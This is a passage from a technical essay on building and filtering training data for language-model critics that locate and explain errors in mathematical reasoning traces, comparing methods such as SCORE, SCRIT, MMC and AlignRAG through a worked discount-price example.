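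MMC lets the annotator find the error anywhere after the split, while the CRPS prompt assumes the error is at the divergence point and asks why the wrong solution's step there is incorrect. For trace B, the analyst would have to explain what is wrong with "20 per cent of 80 is 16", which is correct arithmetic. Such a question encourages answers like Critique 2, which invents an arithmetic slip in that step.

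This happens in CRPS's published examples. One problem involves a wedge cut from a cylindrical log 12 inches across. One cut goes straight across the log, the other slants at 45 degrees, and the two planes meet at a single point on the log's edge. The supposedly inferior solution treats the wedge as half a cylinder and gets the right volume, 216π cubic inches. The analyst still places the divergence at step 1 and calls the shortcut a "fundamental misunderstanding", because the wedge's height varies from one side to the other.

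The wedge is exactly half of a cylinder 12 inches tall, because a second copy turned upside down would fill the other half. The solution didn't justify this step, but the step was correct. The new solution that gpt-5-mini wrote for training repeats the criticism as a warning about a common mistake.

In another example, the task is to find a constant that gives a quadratic expression a minimum of zero. One solution completes the square, and the other sets the partial derivatives to zero. The analyst again places the divergence at step 1, although both methods are valid. Liu and colleagues included this pair to teach efficiency, not to correct a mistake.

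### Looking for a fall in value

The completions that guide a tree search can also help locate errors. If the actor often succeeds from step 4 but never from step 5, step 5 is a reasonable place to look for the error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the paper behind OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find where this drop occurs. It samples completions from a step in the middle of the solution, searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do, and repeats. In its illustration, three rounds trace the error to the seventh step.

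*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines the collapse more carefully, as the first step from which the value stays at 0.1 or less for the rest of the trace. A single unlucky zero doesn't count if the trace recovers. In the jacket example, trace B's value falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at step 2 and presumably to about zero at step 3. This definition places the collapse at step 3, whereas a rule that looked for the first fall of any size would choose step 2.

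Many wrong traces have no step where the model's chance of reaching the correct answer drops sharply. Subhnil and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. In more than half of the wrong traces, the models almost never succeeded even when restarted from the bare problem, so no later step could lower their chances much. Other traces ended in a wrong answer although the models could still have recovered at every step tested. Some traces in both groups presumably still contain an ordinary first error that a critic could explain.

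Where a collapse did exist, a search that tested every second step and then narrowed the interval came within two steps of it in 80.4 per cent of cases. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the same completion results had defined the correct location. Each step was also at least 400 tokens long, so two steps covered at least 800 tokens. Subhnil and colleagues had hoped to find the collapse with less computation by using the models' internal activations, but no single detector they trained did better than guessing a fixed fraction of the way through the trace.

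A deeper limitation is that value measures what a particular model can do from a step. *Beyond the First Error* describes two kinds of mistake. A correct step looks wrong if the model can't finish the problem from there, and a wrong step looks right if the model later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tackles the second kind by having a language model read each successful completion. A completion that explicitly corrects an earlier step counts as a failure for that step. This wouldn't catch trace D, which treats 20 per cent as 20 dollars, because its completions reach 100 without correcting anything and so its value stays high.

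### Checking one step at a time

A model can also check whether each step in a trace follows from the problem and the earlier steps. This check would flag trace D at step 2 and trace B at step 3, and it should pass trace C. Of the three location signals in this table, only the first, divergence from trace A, needs a reference solution, although measuring value requires the right answer.

| Trace | Divergence from A | Fall in value | First step that fails a perfect check |
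|---|---|---|---|
| B: adds 16 dollars | Step 2 | Step 2 or 3, depending on the rule | Step 3 |
| C: works in fifths | Step 2 | None | None |
| D: right by luck | Step 2 | None | Step 2 |
| E: multiplies by 0.8 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 |

Real checkers make mistakes, especially when they have to find the first unsupported step. Chi and Wang tested five models on 100 of their artificial logic chains, each with seven to ten steps. The best, Gemini-3.1, scored 0.941 on labelling individual steps as valid or invalid, but 0.825 on finding the first unsupported step. The gap was wider for GPT-5 (0.866 and 0.575) and Kimi-K2.5 (0.632 and 0.103).

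Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is more than ordinary step-by-step labelling, but arithmetic explains some of the gap between models' scores on the two tasks. To find an error at step 5, a model has to correctly accept four steps and then reject the fifth. If its mistakes were independent, a model that labelled 94.1 per cent of steps correctly, as Gemini-3.1 did, would manage this about 74 per cent of the time (0.941⁵). Gemini-3.1 did better than that. The same calculation for Kimi-K2.5 gives 10 per cent, almost exactly its score. This is only a rough comparison, because the first errors in the test chains were not all at step 5, but the lower scores may not need a special explanation. They still matter for critiques, because even the best model would have criticised the wrong step in about one chain in six, and longer traces give a checker more chances to go wrong.

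A checker that only looks back at earlier steps can also find where an error shows but miss where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second test, which checks whether a step gives a valid basis for the next one. In trace B, step 2 passes the first test because it is true, but fails the second because step 3 doesn't validly follow from it. The paper's system, PRO, breaks the reasoning at such points into smaller steps and checks them again. It then shortlists possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

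Wang and colleagues tested PRO on 400 school-mathematics solutions from ProcessBench. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, it located the first error in 76.8 per cent of the faulty solutions, compared with 71.0 per cent for a method that checks only backwards. It also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 90.7 per cent against 97.4 per cent, so some of the gain may come from flagging errors more readily. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the two methods located the same share of errors.

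The evidence for looking ahead is stronger on long chains. In an addition puzzle of adjustable size, PRO scored slightly lower than the backward check on the smallest version (98.4 against 99.4) and clearly higher on the largest (56.5 against 46.6). This would be expected if errors in longer chains can spread through more steps before they become noticeable.

A label has to name one step, so it matters a great deal whether trace B's error counts as step 2 or step 3. This matters less for a written critique. Critique 4 mentions both steps because an actor needs both to understand the mistake.

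The signals fail on different traces, which is a reason to combine them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses completions together with a model that judges steps. Another option is for the annotator to find where the trace diverges from a reference solution and check forward from there until a step fails. In trace B this takes two correct verdicts, however long the shared opening is. If each verdict has a 94.1 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting both right would be about 89 per cent. This shortcut saves no checking when the two solutions use different methods from the first line, and it fails if the shared opening already contains the error.

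## Writing the critique from the comparison

If the prompt asks only for feedback, an annotator that sees traces A and B side by side could still write any of the four critiques of the jacket problem, including the vague one and the false one. Researchers therefore require the annotator to copy steps, quote the trace or supply a correction. These formats make a vague critique harder to write and let a program check part of the result.

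### Five prompts

In SCORE, Zhang and colleagues give the annotator the question, the wrong solution labelled "Answer 1 (Incorrect)" and the right one labelled "Answer 2 (Correct)". The annotator copies each step of Answer 1 and writes feedback under it, either "This step is correct" or "This is incorrect" with a reason, so that each comment is tied to a particular step. The last step of every solution states the final answer, and the feedback there must give the right answer, taken from Answer 2. This requirement is meant to force the annotator to use the correct solution as a reference.

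The prompt includes two worked examples for the annotator to imitate. In one, Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her twice as much, so she needs 5 dollars more. The wrong solution leaves out the 50 dollars she started with and gets 55 by subtracting 15 and 30 from 100. Its second step also includes the false statement that the parents' 15 dollars is "half of the remaining amount". The sample feedback criticises this statement, although the calculation doesn't use it. The feedback on that step mentions that Betty has half the money, but not that the solution leaves it out. An annotator that imitates this example could find a false statement and miss the mistake that caused the wrong answer. This matters because SCORE trains its critic only on the feedback for the first faulty step.

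The annotator in Tang and colleagues' SCRIT first studies the reference solution and notes the main concepts, critical steps and likely pitfalls. For the jacket problem, it might note that the discount applies to the original price and that taking 20 per cent of 80 is a likely pitfall. It then uses these notes to check the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error to name its type and suggest a fix. Next it gives a verdict on the whole solution and the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Finally, it writes a correction that follows the original solution up to the error and continues correctly from there.

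Tang and colleagues argue that valid solutions to a problem share concepts and key strategies, even when they look different. This is true of traces A and C, which both treat 80 dollars as four fifths of the original price. It is less obviously true of one of the CRPS examples, where the two methods are completing the square and setting derivatives to zero.

The correction gives some evidence of whether the annotator understood the error. Tang and colleagues found that a critic can name the right step for the wrong reason. In a handshake problem, a critic rejected the same step as the human labellers, but its corrected solution had 22 handshakes instead of 12.

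AlignRAG has a looser format. Wei and colleagues show the annotator the documents, a weak response and a better one, which they call "gold". The annotator explains how the gold response leads to the answer, lists the errors and unsupported claims in the weak one, and suggests how to bring it closer to the gold one. The paper describes two operations, a raw critique and then a rewrite that turns it into advice, using the gold response as a guide. The annotator doesn't have to quote anything or name a step, so it decides how specific to be. In the published template for training examples, the whole gold response follows the critique, so the target text reveals the answer.

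The published prompt for generating the responses includes the right answer and a question about how the documents lead to it, but the algorithm doesn't list the answer as an input. If the models were given the answer, far fewer of the reference responses would be wrong than the four in ten estimated earlier from the model's ordinary accuracy.

For CRPS, Liu and colleagues have the analyst fill in a form with a step critique, which covers the point where the solutions diverge, and a strategy critique, which compares the two approaches as a whole. The form ends with a pattern to follow and a pitfall to avoid.

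One of their examples shows why strategy needs its own entry. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange coloured pegs on a triangular board, and the wrong solution multiplies factorials as if the board were rectangular. A comment on the multiplication alone would miss that mistake. When Liu and colleagues used only step critiques, the trained model's average accuracy fell from 50.4 per cent to 49.0, and with only strategy critiques it fell to 48.7. Like the other CRPS results, these figures are only indirect evidence about critics.

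*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* uses the strictest of the five formats. Its critiques guide a scoring model during training instead of serving as examples for a critic. The annotator may write at most 120 words and list at most five errors, one per line. Each line starts with an exact quotation of up to ten words from the faulty solution, followed by one short sentence about what is wrong there. A program can search the solution for an exact quotation, but not reliably for a paraphrase, and the ten-word limit stops the annotator from quoting a whole paragraph. The faulty solution comes before the reference, which makes the annotator less likely to quote the reference by mistake.

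The prompt's instructions are not entirely consistent. The annotator is supposed to list every plausible location if it is unsure where the reasoning first fails, but a later instruction limits it to errors it is certain about.

The same paper tests what the quotation and the reason each contribute. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, faulty traces along with critiques by GPT-5.2. They measured how much the model's predictions changed just after the first error, and how far they shifted away from the trace's actual continuation. The table gives averages over three sets of problems, in standard deviations of the signal's normal variation within a trace.

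| Critique | Change after the error | Turn against the faulty text |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation and reason | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Reason only | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Quotation only | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The quotation was more useful for showing the model where to react, and the reason for turning it away from the mistake. An actor that rewrites its solution might use them differently, but it also needs to know where the error is and what is wrong.

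### Two formats applied to the jacket problem

Trace B needs a fourth step, "The answer is 96", to fit SCORE's format. A good annotator might then write:

- Step 1: The jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 per cent discount. Feedback: This step is correct.
- Step 2: 20 per cent of 80 is 16. Feedback: This step is correct.
- Step 3: So the original price was 80 + 16 = 96. Feedback: This is incorrect. The shop took 20 per cent off the original price, but 16 dollars is 20 per cent of the sale price.
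- Step 4: The answer is 96. Feedback: The correct answer should be 100.

In the quotation format, the critique might be a single line:

- Error 1: "so the original price was 80 + 16" – The 16 dollars is 20 per cent of the sale price, but the discount was 20 per cent of the original price.

The second version is shorter and doesn't reveal the answer. SCORE's version reveals it, but only in step 4, which Zhang and colleagues remove when they cut off the critique after the first error.

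SCORE also requires a verdict on step 2, and neither option is quite right. The arithmetic is correct, so "incorrect" would reject a true statement, but "correct" would not show that the reasoning starts to go wrong there. The quotation format lets the annotator skip step 2 or list it as a second possible location.

Both formats rule out critique 1, "This solution misunderstands percentages", because it isn't attached to any part of the trace. They still allow critique 2, the invented arithmetic slip, which fits the quotation format: "20 per cent of 80 is 16" – The correct figure is 18. A format can force a critique to be specific, but accuracy has to come from the annotator, the reference and the later filtering.

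### Why a reference should help

Zhang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for showing the annotator a correct solution. Let q be the question, s⁻ the faulty solution, s⁺ the correct one and c a critique. M(c | q, s⁻) is the probability that the model writes c after reading the question and the faulty solution.

Suppose the model first writes a critique and then a new solution. They define the best critique as the one that maximises

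M(c | q, s⁻) × M(s⁺ | q, s⁻, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to write the critique without help. The second is how likely it is to reach the correct solution after reading the critique. Both must be high for a good critique, but an annotator without a reference can use only the first.

If the annotator also sees the correct solution, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each critique as

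M(c | q, s⁻, s⁺) = M(c | q, s⁻) × M(s⁺ | q, s⁻, c) / M(s⁺ | q, s⁻)

The denominator is the same for every critique. The critique that is most probable with the reference in view is therefore the one that maximises the product, which is the best critique by their definition. (The denominator is the sum of the products for all possible critiques. The paper's first equation omits the sum, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

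Some invented numbers for trace B, with trace A as the reference, show how this works. Suppose the annotator can write only four critiques.

| Critique | Probability without the reference | Chance that it leads to trace A | Product | Probability with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is correct" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Critique 1 (vague) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| Critique 3 (gives the answer) | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.34 |
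| Critique 4 (explains the error) | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.042 | 0.40 |

The reference cuts the rate at which the annotator approves the faulty solution from 70 per cent to 7 per cent, because approving trace B almost never leads to trace A. This plausibly explains how a reference reduces rubber-stamping.

The table also shows a weakness in the definition. Critique 3 is a close second and would win if its probability without the reference were 0.05 instead of 0.04. A critique scores well if it leads the model to the reference solution, and giving away the answer does that very well. The definition also favours the reference's method. If a student worked in fifths and made a slip, the critique most likely to produce trace A might be "use the equation 0.8p = 80", even though the student only needed to fix the slip.

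The argument also assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, but a language model is not guaranteed to obey Bayes' theorem across different prompts. The proof identifies the critique that a perfectly consistent model would prefer, and a real model may not find it.

Experiments in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* suggest that a model gains little from a reference solution unless the comparison is written out as a critique. When Qwen3-1.7B scored the faulty trace with the reference in view but no critique, its predictions hardly changed at the first error (−0.17 to 0.14 on the scale used above). When it first wrote a critique from the same reference and then scored the trace with that critique in view, the changes were 0.16 to 0.25. With GPT-5.2's critiques, they were 0.75 to 0.99. All the critiques drew on a correct solution, so much of the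 value seems to come from carrying out the comparison, which some models do far better than others.

### What still goes wrong

An annotator told which solution is correct may treat every departure from it as an error. AlignRAG encourages this by prompting for advice that brings the weak response closer to the gold one. The annotator would then advise setting up an equation in Trace C, although the trace's reasoning is sound.

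The CRPS prompt creates a similar pressure. The paper prints only one version, which labels the second solution incorrect, but CRPS also compares correct solutions with longer correct ones. If Liu and colleagues used the same label for these, the analyst had to explain an error that didn't exist. This may have happened with the wedge problem, where the analyst criticized a valid shortcut that had reached the right volume. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that the analyst may attribute a calculation slip to a deep failure of strategy, or the reverse.

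SCRIT has some protection because half of the solutions its annotator sees are correct. But Tang and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the annotator approves every intermediate step and then rejects the final answer because it doesn't match the reference. In one case, the first error in a solution to a trigonometric equation was at step 12. The annotator missed the error even though it had the reference, and its own correction reached a conflicting answer. Tang and colleagues added a filter to remove such critiques.

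This failure would be particularly damaging in SCORE's format. An annotator could mark steps 1 to 3 of trace B as correct and write "The correct answer should be 100" under step 4. The critique would have the required form and the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues trimmed it to the first criticised step, only the answer would remain, and the critic would learn to write critiques like critique 3.

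Small models can go wrong in this way even when the prompt says that the final answer is wrong. One puzzle in the quotation experiments involves islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The faulty solution treats a statement as always false when it is always true. GPT-5.2 quoted the sentence just before the mistake and the conclusion that followed from it, and explained correctly what was wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, which had written the solution, listed five "errors", called all five correct, and then copied the reference answer. One of the five concerned a statement by Peter, who says nothing in the puzzle.

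Quotations can also come from the wrong place. The prompt requires every quotation to come from the faulty solution and twice forbids quoting the reference. Even so, when Qwen3-1.7B critiqued a calculus solution, it quoted a line from its own instructions. Its explanation was right, but the quotation did not show where the mistake was. Weaker annotators also mistook some references for a second student's attempt because those references were long, unedited chains of reasoning. The researchers replaced them with clean derivations.

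Sometimes an annotator sees the right answer and still argues for its own. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, observed this while building agents that learn from stored critiques without any change to their weights. Their critic receives a question, the agent's answer and the correct answer, and uses the same underlying model as the agent. If the model has learned something false, the critic may repeat it in the critique. Their remedy is to fix the order of the critique:

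1. Assertion: restate the correct answer and judge whether the agent got it right.
2. Rationale: explain why, for this question.
3. Reflection: draw a more general lesson for similar questions.

Hassell and colleagues report that this order greatly reduced the problem. SCORE uses the opposite order, and its annotator judges every step before reaching the right answer in the last line.

Restating the answer first can't give the model knowledge it lacks, though. One sample critique concerns whether short courses of a stomach-acid drug make symptoms worse afterwards. It says they don't, and supports this with what "studies have shown", without naming any. The critic had been given the verdict but no studies, so it had to construct reasons for someone else's conclusion, much as models do when they explain human preferences.

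In mathematics, an annotator can at least check its reasons by calculating. In a test on medical statements, all six models that Hassell and colleagues tried did worse with critiques of similar cases than with no examples. The differences were only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on 250 questions, and the researchers suggest that the questions shared too few facts for the critiques to help.

### Choosing the annotator

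Many of these failures look like a lack of ability, which suggests using the strongest annotator available. Wei and colleagues compared two annotators in AlignRAG, with surprising results. They trained critics of the same size on critiques from an 8-billion-parameter annotator and from one nine times larger, written with and without the better response in view. The table shows the accuracy that actors reached with these critics' help, averaged over seven datasets and three actors.

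| Annotator | Without the better response | With the better response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 49.5 | 52.6 |

The better response added three percentage points, while the larger annotator added almost nothing. Some of that gain may come from the appended response teaching the critic to write better answers as well as better critiques. The larger annotator did have a small advantage, 0.2 to 1.6 points, when Wei and colleagues added the critic to another question-answering system, InstructRAG.

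The quotation experiments suggest the opposite. The table below shows how often at least one quotation fell within five sentences of a real error in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. All three annotators saw a correct solution, and the ranges cover three sets of problems.

| Annotator | Near a real error | Quotations found in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57–67 per cent | 95–98 per cent |
| Qwen3-8B | 22–27 per cent | 82–96 per cent |
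| Qwen3-1.7B | 18–21 per cent | 64–77 per cent |

The two smaller models did even worse than their scores make it seem, because random quotes would sometimes land near an error. These traces have around 500 sentences, so an annotator that quoted five at random would land within five sentences of a given error about 10 per cent of the time. If the trace contained several errors, it would land near at least one of them more often.

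Length probably explains much of the disagreement. A solution to a school problem may have seven steps, and an annotator can compare all of them with the reference. Finding one bad sentence among 500 is much harder. Even on school mathematics, only 33 per cent of the critiques that Gemma-7B wrote for SCORE passed the format rules, compared with 64 per cent for LLaMA-2-13B. On common-sense questions, more than 85 per cent of each model's critiques passed. Zhang and colleagues could tolerate this because the rules discard bad critiques automatically, so a weak annotator mostly wastes computing time. Liu and colleagues, whose analyst has to compare entire strategies, doubt that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters could do the job and use gpt-5-mini.

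One practical argument for self-annotation is that the most capable model has no stronger annotator to learn from. Tang and colleagues designed SCRIT for this situation. They also used the trained critic as the annotator for a second and then a third round of training, and its scores rose each time. In experiments by Hassell and colleagues, examples with self-written critiques raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the same kind of examples with only the right answers. So a model can benefit from writing its own explanation of an answer, at least when the answer is known to be right.

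Inaccurate critiques may also do less harm in training than their error rate suggests. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* reports a small training run on 320 logic puzzles, in which Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was trained with either its own critiques or gpt-5-mini's. On larger puzzles than it had trained on, accuracy was 56.7 per cent without critiques, 59.3 with its own and 60.6 with gpt-5-mini's. Olmo's own critiques therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that gpt-5-mini's did. The gpt-5-mini critiques may have helped more partly because the model generated nearly 3,000 tokens for each one, including its reasoning, while Olmo generated only 175.

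## Filtering out bad critiques

Critics can learn something even from inaccurate critiques, but most pipelines try to remove bad ones automatically before training. A program can check a critique's format, and a model can test the critique by using it to revise the faulty solution.

### Format rules and survival rates

SCORE's step-by-step format lets Zhang and colleagues apply three rules that need no understanding of mathematics:

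1. The critique has the same number of steps and pieces of feedback.
2. Each step is an exact copy from the faulty solution.
3. The feedback on the last step gives the right answer.

In the jacket problem, a critique of trace B fails rule 1 if it gives no feedback on step 2. It fails rule 2 if it copies step 3 as "80 + 20 = 100". Rule 3 catches annotators that see the right answer and still argue for their own, as the critic models used by Hassell and colleagues sometimes did. But none of the rules checks whether the explanation is correct. An annotator could claim under step 2 that 20 per cent of 80 is 18 and write 100 under the last step, and its critique would still pass.

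Zhang and colleagues therefore add a revision filter. They give the annotator model the question, the wrong solution and its own critique, and ask for a corrected solution. If the new answer is wrong, they discard the critique. They reason that a model that follows instructions reasonably well should be able to correct the solution if the critique is clear and free of errors.

| Annotator and questions | Raw critiques | After the rules | After revision | Share kept |
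|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, GSM8K | 56,843 | 36,337 | 14,499 | 25.5 per cent |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 52,669 | 17,209 | 4,623 | 8.8 per cent |
| LLaMA-2-13B, CommonsenseQA | 42,705 | 36,436 | 24,511 | 57.4 per cent |
| Gemma-7B, CommonsenseQA | 40,604 | 35,929 | 12,972 | 31.9 per cent |

On GSM8K, 40 per cent of the LLaMA critiques that passed the rules also passed the revision filter, compared with 27 per cent of the Gemma critiques. The higher rates on CommonsenseQA (67 and 36 per cent) don't mean that the critiques were better, because each question has five options and a model that rules out its first answer has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right one. Gemma's 36 per cent is not far above that. Liu and colleagues, who built MMC, left out most multiple-choice and true/false questions because they often made the annotations inconsistent.

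Discarding three quarters of the critiques may not reduce accuracy much. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA on different amounts of the filtered GSM8K data, accuracy stopped improving at around 10,000 examples.

### Good critiques can fail and bad ones can pass

A revision depends on the actor as well as the critique. In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, the critic correctly points out that the actor mixed up two sides of a triangle, but the actor doesn't fix the mistake. A revision filter would count the failed revision against the critique.

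*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) used separate models to write, criticise and revise solutions, and changed the size of one at a time, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On a meeting-planning task, the score varied by 32 percentage points with the size of the reviser but by only 9 with the size of the critic.

They also examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made a solution worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser damaged parts of the solution that were already correct. In the other nine, the reviser followed misleading advice, which the largest reviser ignored when given the same critique. The success of a revision therefore depends on the reviser as well as the critique.

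Asking for several revisions makes the result depend less on luck. In MMC, the actor revises each faulty solution ten times, and Liu and colleagues keep the critique if at least three revisions are right. Xi and colleagues also ask for ten revisions in AutoMathCritique, but accuracy must exceed 0.3, which, read literally, means at least four must be right.

Xi and colleagues call this soft filtering, in contrast to hard filtering, which keeps a critique after a single success. They use the higher threshold partly because an actor may ignore a poor critique and fix the solution from its own knowledge. They acknowledge that some poor critiques still get through.

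### How often an empty critique passes

Suppose a critique of trace B says only "Check your work." If each revision has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least three successes in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

The three subtracted terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two successes. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Chance that a revision is right | One revision (SCORE) | At least 1 of 10 (hard filtering) | At least 3 of 10 (MMC) | At least 4 of 10 (AutoMathCritique) |
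|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 20 per cent | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 30 per cent | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

If the actor succeeds 10 per cent of the time without useful advice, an empty critique passes MMC's filter with probability 0.07. At 30 per cent, the probability is 0.62. A helpful critique that raises the actor's success to 50 per cent passes with probability 0.95. If an annotator wrote equal numbers of helpful and empty critiques for a problem with a 30 per cent baseline, about 40 per cent of those that passed would be empty.

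Sampling probably makes this worse, because it favours questions that the actor solves about half the time. Fixing its own wrong solution may be harder for an actor than starting afresh, but on these questions it will often succeed without help.

A fixed threshold also penalises critiques of hard problems. A critique that raises the actor's success rate from zero to 20 per cent is valuable, but it passes with probability 0.32, about half the pass rate of an empty critique on the problem with the 30 per cent baseline.

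### Comparing with revision without a critique

A better filter would measure how much the critique improves the actor's revision. The actor would revise the same solution with and without the critique, and the critique would pass only if it helped enough. Both prompts should say that the solution is wrong, or the critique will get credit for revealing that fact. Xi and colleagues define revision without a critique, which they call direct refinement, but their filter doesn't use it as a baseline.

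This comparison needs more revisions to be reliable. Suppose the actor revises ten times with the critique and ten times without, and the critique passes if it gives at least three more successes. With a baseline success rate of 30 per cent, an empty critique now passes only 11 per cent of the time, but a critique that raises the rate to 50 per cent passes only 41 per cent of the time. With 100 revisions each way and a margin of ten successes, the figures would be about 7 and 94 per cent. This would take a lot of computing, although all critiques of the same solution could share one baseline, and SCORE can have up to nine per wrong solution, one for each correct solution paired with it.

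Yang and colleagues make this comparison for whole systems. Compared with revision without a critique, critiques from even their smallest critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved results by about 8 percentage points on logic puzzles and 10 on meeting planning. So critiques can help more than a second attempt alone, but we can't tell from an average which critiques helped.

Another option is to judge the critique's text as well as the revision. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that checking only whether the revision is correct may let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. They keep a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. This extra check can be wrong, but Nie and colleagues found that judging one proposed error is often easier than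 judging a whole solution.

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that works as a rough test of revision filters. For each question they looked for a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and gave it to the actor alongside its other answers to the same question. They repeated this with a random critique and with one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they counted how often at least one of 16 final answers was right:

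- 92.4 per cent with the critique that had fixed an answer.
- 87.4 per cent with a random critique.
- 83.3 per cent with the critique that had spoiled an answer.
- 83.8 per cent without any critique or revision.

A critique that works once tends to work again on the same question. It may explain something useful, but a critique that simply names the right option would also help with every other answer to that question.

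### Critiques that give away the answer

Comparing with a baseline does nothing to prevent answer leakage. Critique 3 of the jacket problem, which just says that the price was 100 dollars, would raise the actor's success to nearly 100 per cent and pass easily. The greater danger is that a leaked answer can hide a false diagnosis. Here is critique 2 with the answer added:

"Step 2 has an arithmetic slip: 20 per cent of 80 is 18. The original price was 100 dollars."

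An actor that followed the first sentence would get 98, but one that copied the second would get 100, so the critique would pass the filter. A critic trained on such examples would learn to invent arithmetic errors. It would also learn to state the right answer, which it has to work out itself once it no longer has the reference solution.

SCORE's third rule requires the last line of every critique to contain the right answer. If the actor sees this line during revision, the filter may test little more than copying. In the sample correction prompt, the early steps have feedback but the final answer has none, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues hid the last line, although the paper doesn't say so. Either way, the filter tests feedback on several steps, while the critic trains only on feedback for the first faulty one. A revision might therefore succeed because of a later comment that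 the critic never trains on.

MMC's annotator prompt forbids revealing the answer, and Liu and colleagues say their critic finds errors without doing so. But some of their published critiques reveal it or come close. One says that a function's maximum "should be at x = 3". Another gives the correct period when the question asks when spending per student in Jamaica rose fastest. A third corrects an equation to z + 4 = 7 when the question asks for z, so the actor only has to subtract 4 from 7.

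AutoMathCritique has the same problem. One published example asks how many positive whole numbers make x² + 4x + 4 less than 20. The critique correctly explains that the solution should have compared (x + 2)² with 20 instead of 16, then adds that the correct count is 2. Xi and colleagues had five random samples of 100 examples checked by crowdworkers, who rated only 1.2 per cent as low quality. But a critique like the one above is true and clearly explained, so a checker could easily approve it.

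A program could catch the most obvious cases by searching each critique for the final answer. It would reject critique 3 and keep critique 4, which mentions 76.80 and 80 but not 100. It would miss z + 4 = 7 and reject some good critiques that contain the same number for another reason.

### MMC and Critic-V

*Critic-V* (2024) presents a critic that can be added to existing models to give feedback while they reason. The critic learned from errors that GPT-4 had inserted into answers. Liu and colleagues blame leakage for some of its results. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when they paired each critic with Qwen2-VL-7B.

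| Benchmark | Actor alone | With Critic-V | With MMC's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 60.7 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| ScienceQA | 80.1 | 74.5 | 91.7 |
| MathVista | 58.2 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| MathVerse | 31.9 | 32.9 | 39.0 |

In Critic-V's set-up, the actor usually answers in a word or a short phrase, so there is little reasoning to revise. Liu and colleagues argue that the actor mostly copies the answer from the feedback. If so, the result depends on how often the critic's answer is right, and a wrong answer from the critic can replace a correct one from the actor. This could explain why Critic-V helps so much on MathVista but hurts performance on two other benchmarks.

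However, the comparison doesn't prove this. Liu and colleagues don't count how often either critic reveals the answer, and the two systems also differ in their training data and in how much reasoning the actor writes. Some of the MMC critic's gains could come from leakage too.

### SCRIT's self-check

SCRIT's critiques already include a corrected solution, so the filter needs no separate revision. Tang and colleagues have the annotator model judge the correction without seeing the reference, and they keep the critique only if the model finds no error in any step.

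The judgement is a direct critique, so it risks the rubber-stamping that Tang and colleagues set out to avoid. Since the same model is both annotator and judge, the judge may also share the misunderstanding that led to a bad correction. The published rule doesn't compare the correction's answer with the known one, although this would take almost no extra work. The check would be imperfect because models also produced the answer key, and when people checked 100 of its answers, about 85 per cent were right.

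Even so, SCRIT kept only 342,000 of 665,000 critiques, or 51.4 per cent, after the judge checked them. The rate was 91.8 per cent on GSM8K but only 27.1 per cent on olympiad problems, and it fell to 15.5 per cent on problems where the seven models had given seven different answers. Bad corrections are presumably more common on hard problems, but the judge may also reject good corrections that it can't follow, and these rates don't show how much each contributes.

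Critiques of right solutions probably passed the filter much more often than critiques of wrong ones, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. Tang and colleagues trained on a balanced set of 170,000 examples, so about 85,000 were critiques of wrong solutions. If no other critiques of wrong solutions passed, the survival rate was about 26 per cent for wrong solutions and 77 per cent for right ones. Such a gap would make sense, because a right solution needs no correction and the annotator only has to repeat it.

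The filter therefore favours easy problems, though this might not harm the critic's scores much. When Tang and colleagues chose training problems on which the models had given fewer distinct answers, the critic's score for locating errors rose by 2.1 points and its score for correcting solutions fell by 0.6.

### How much filtering helps

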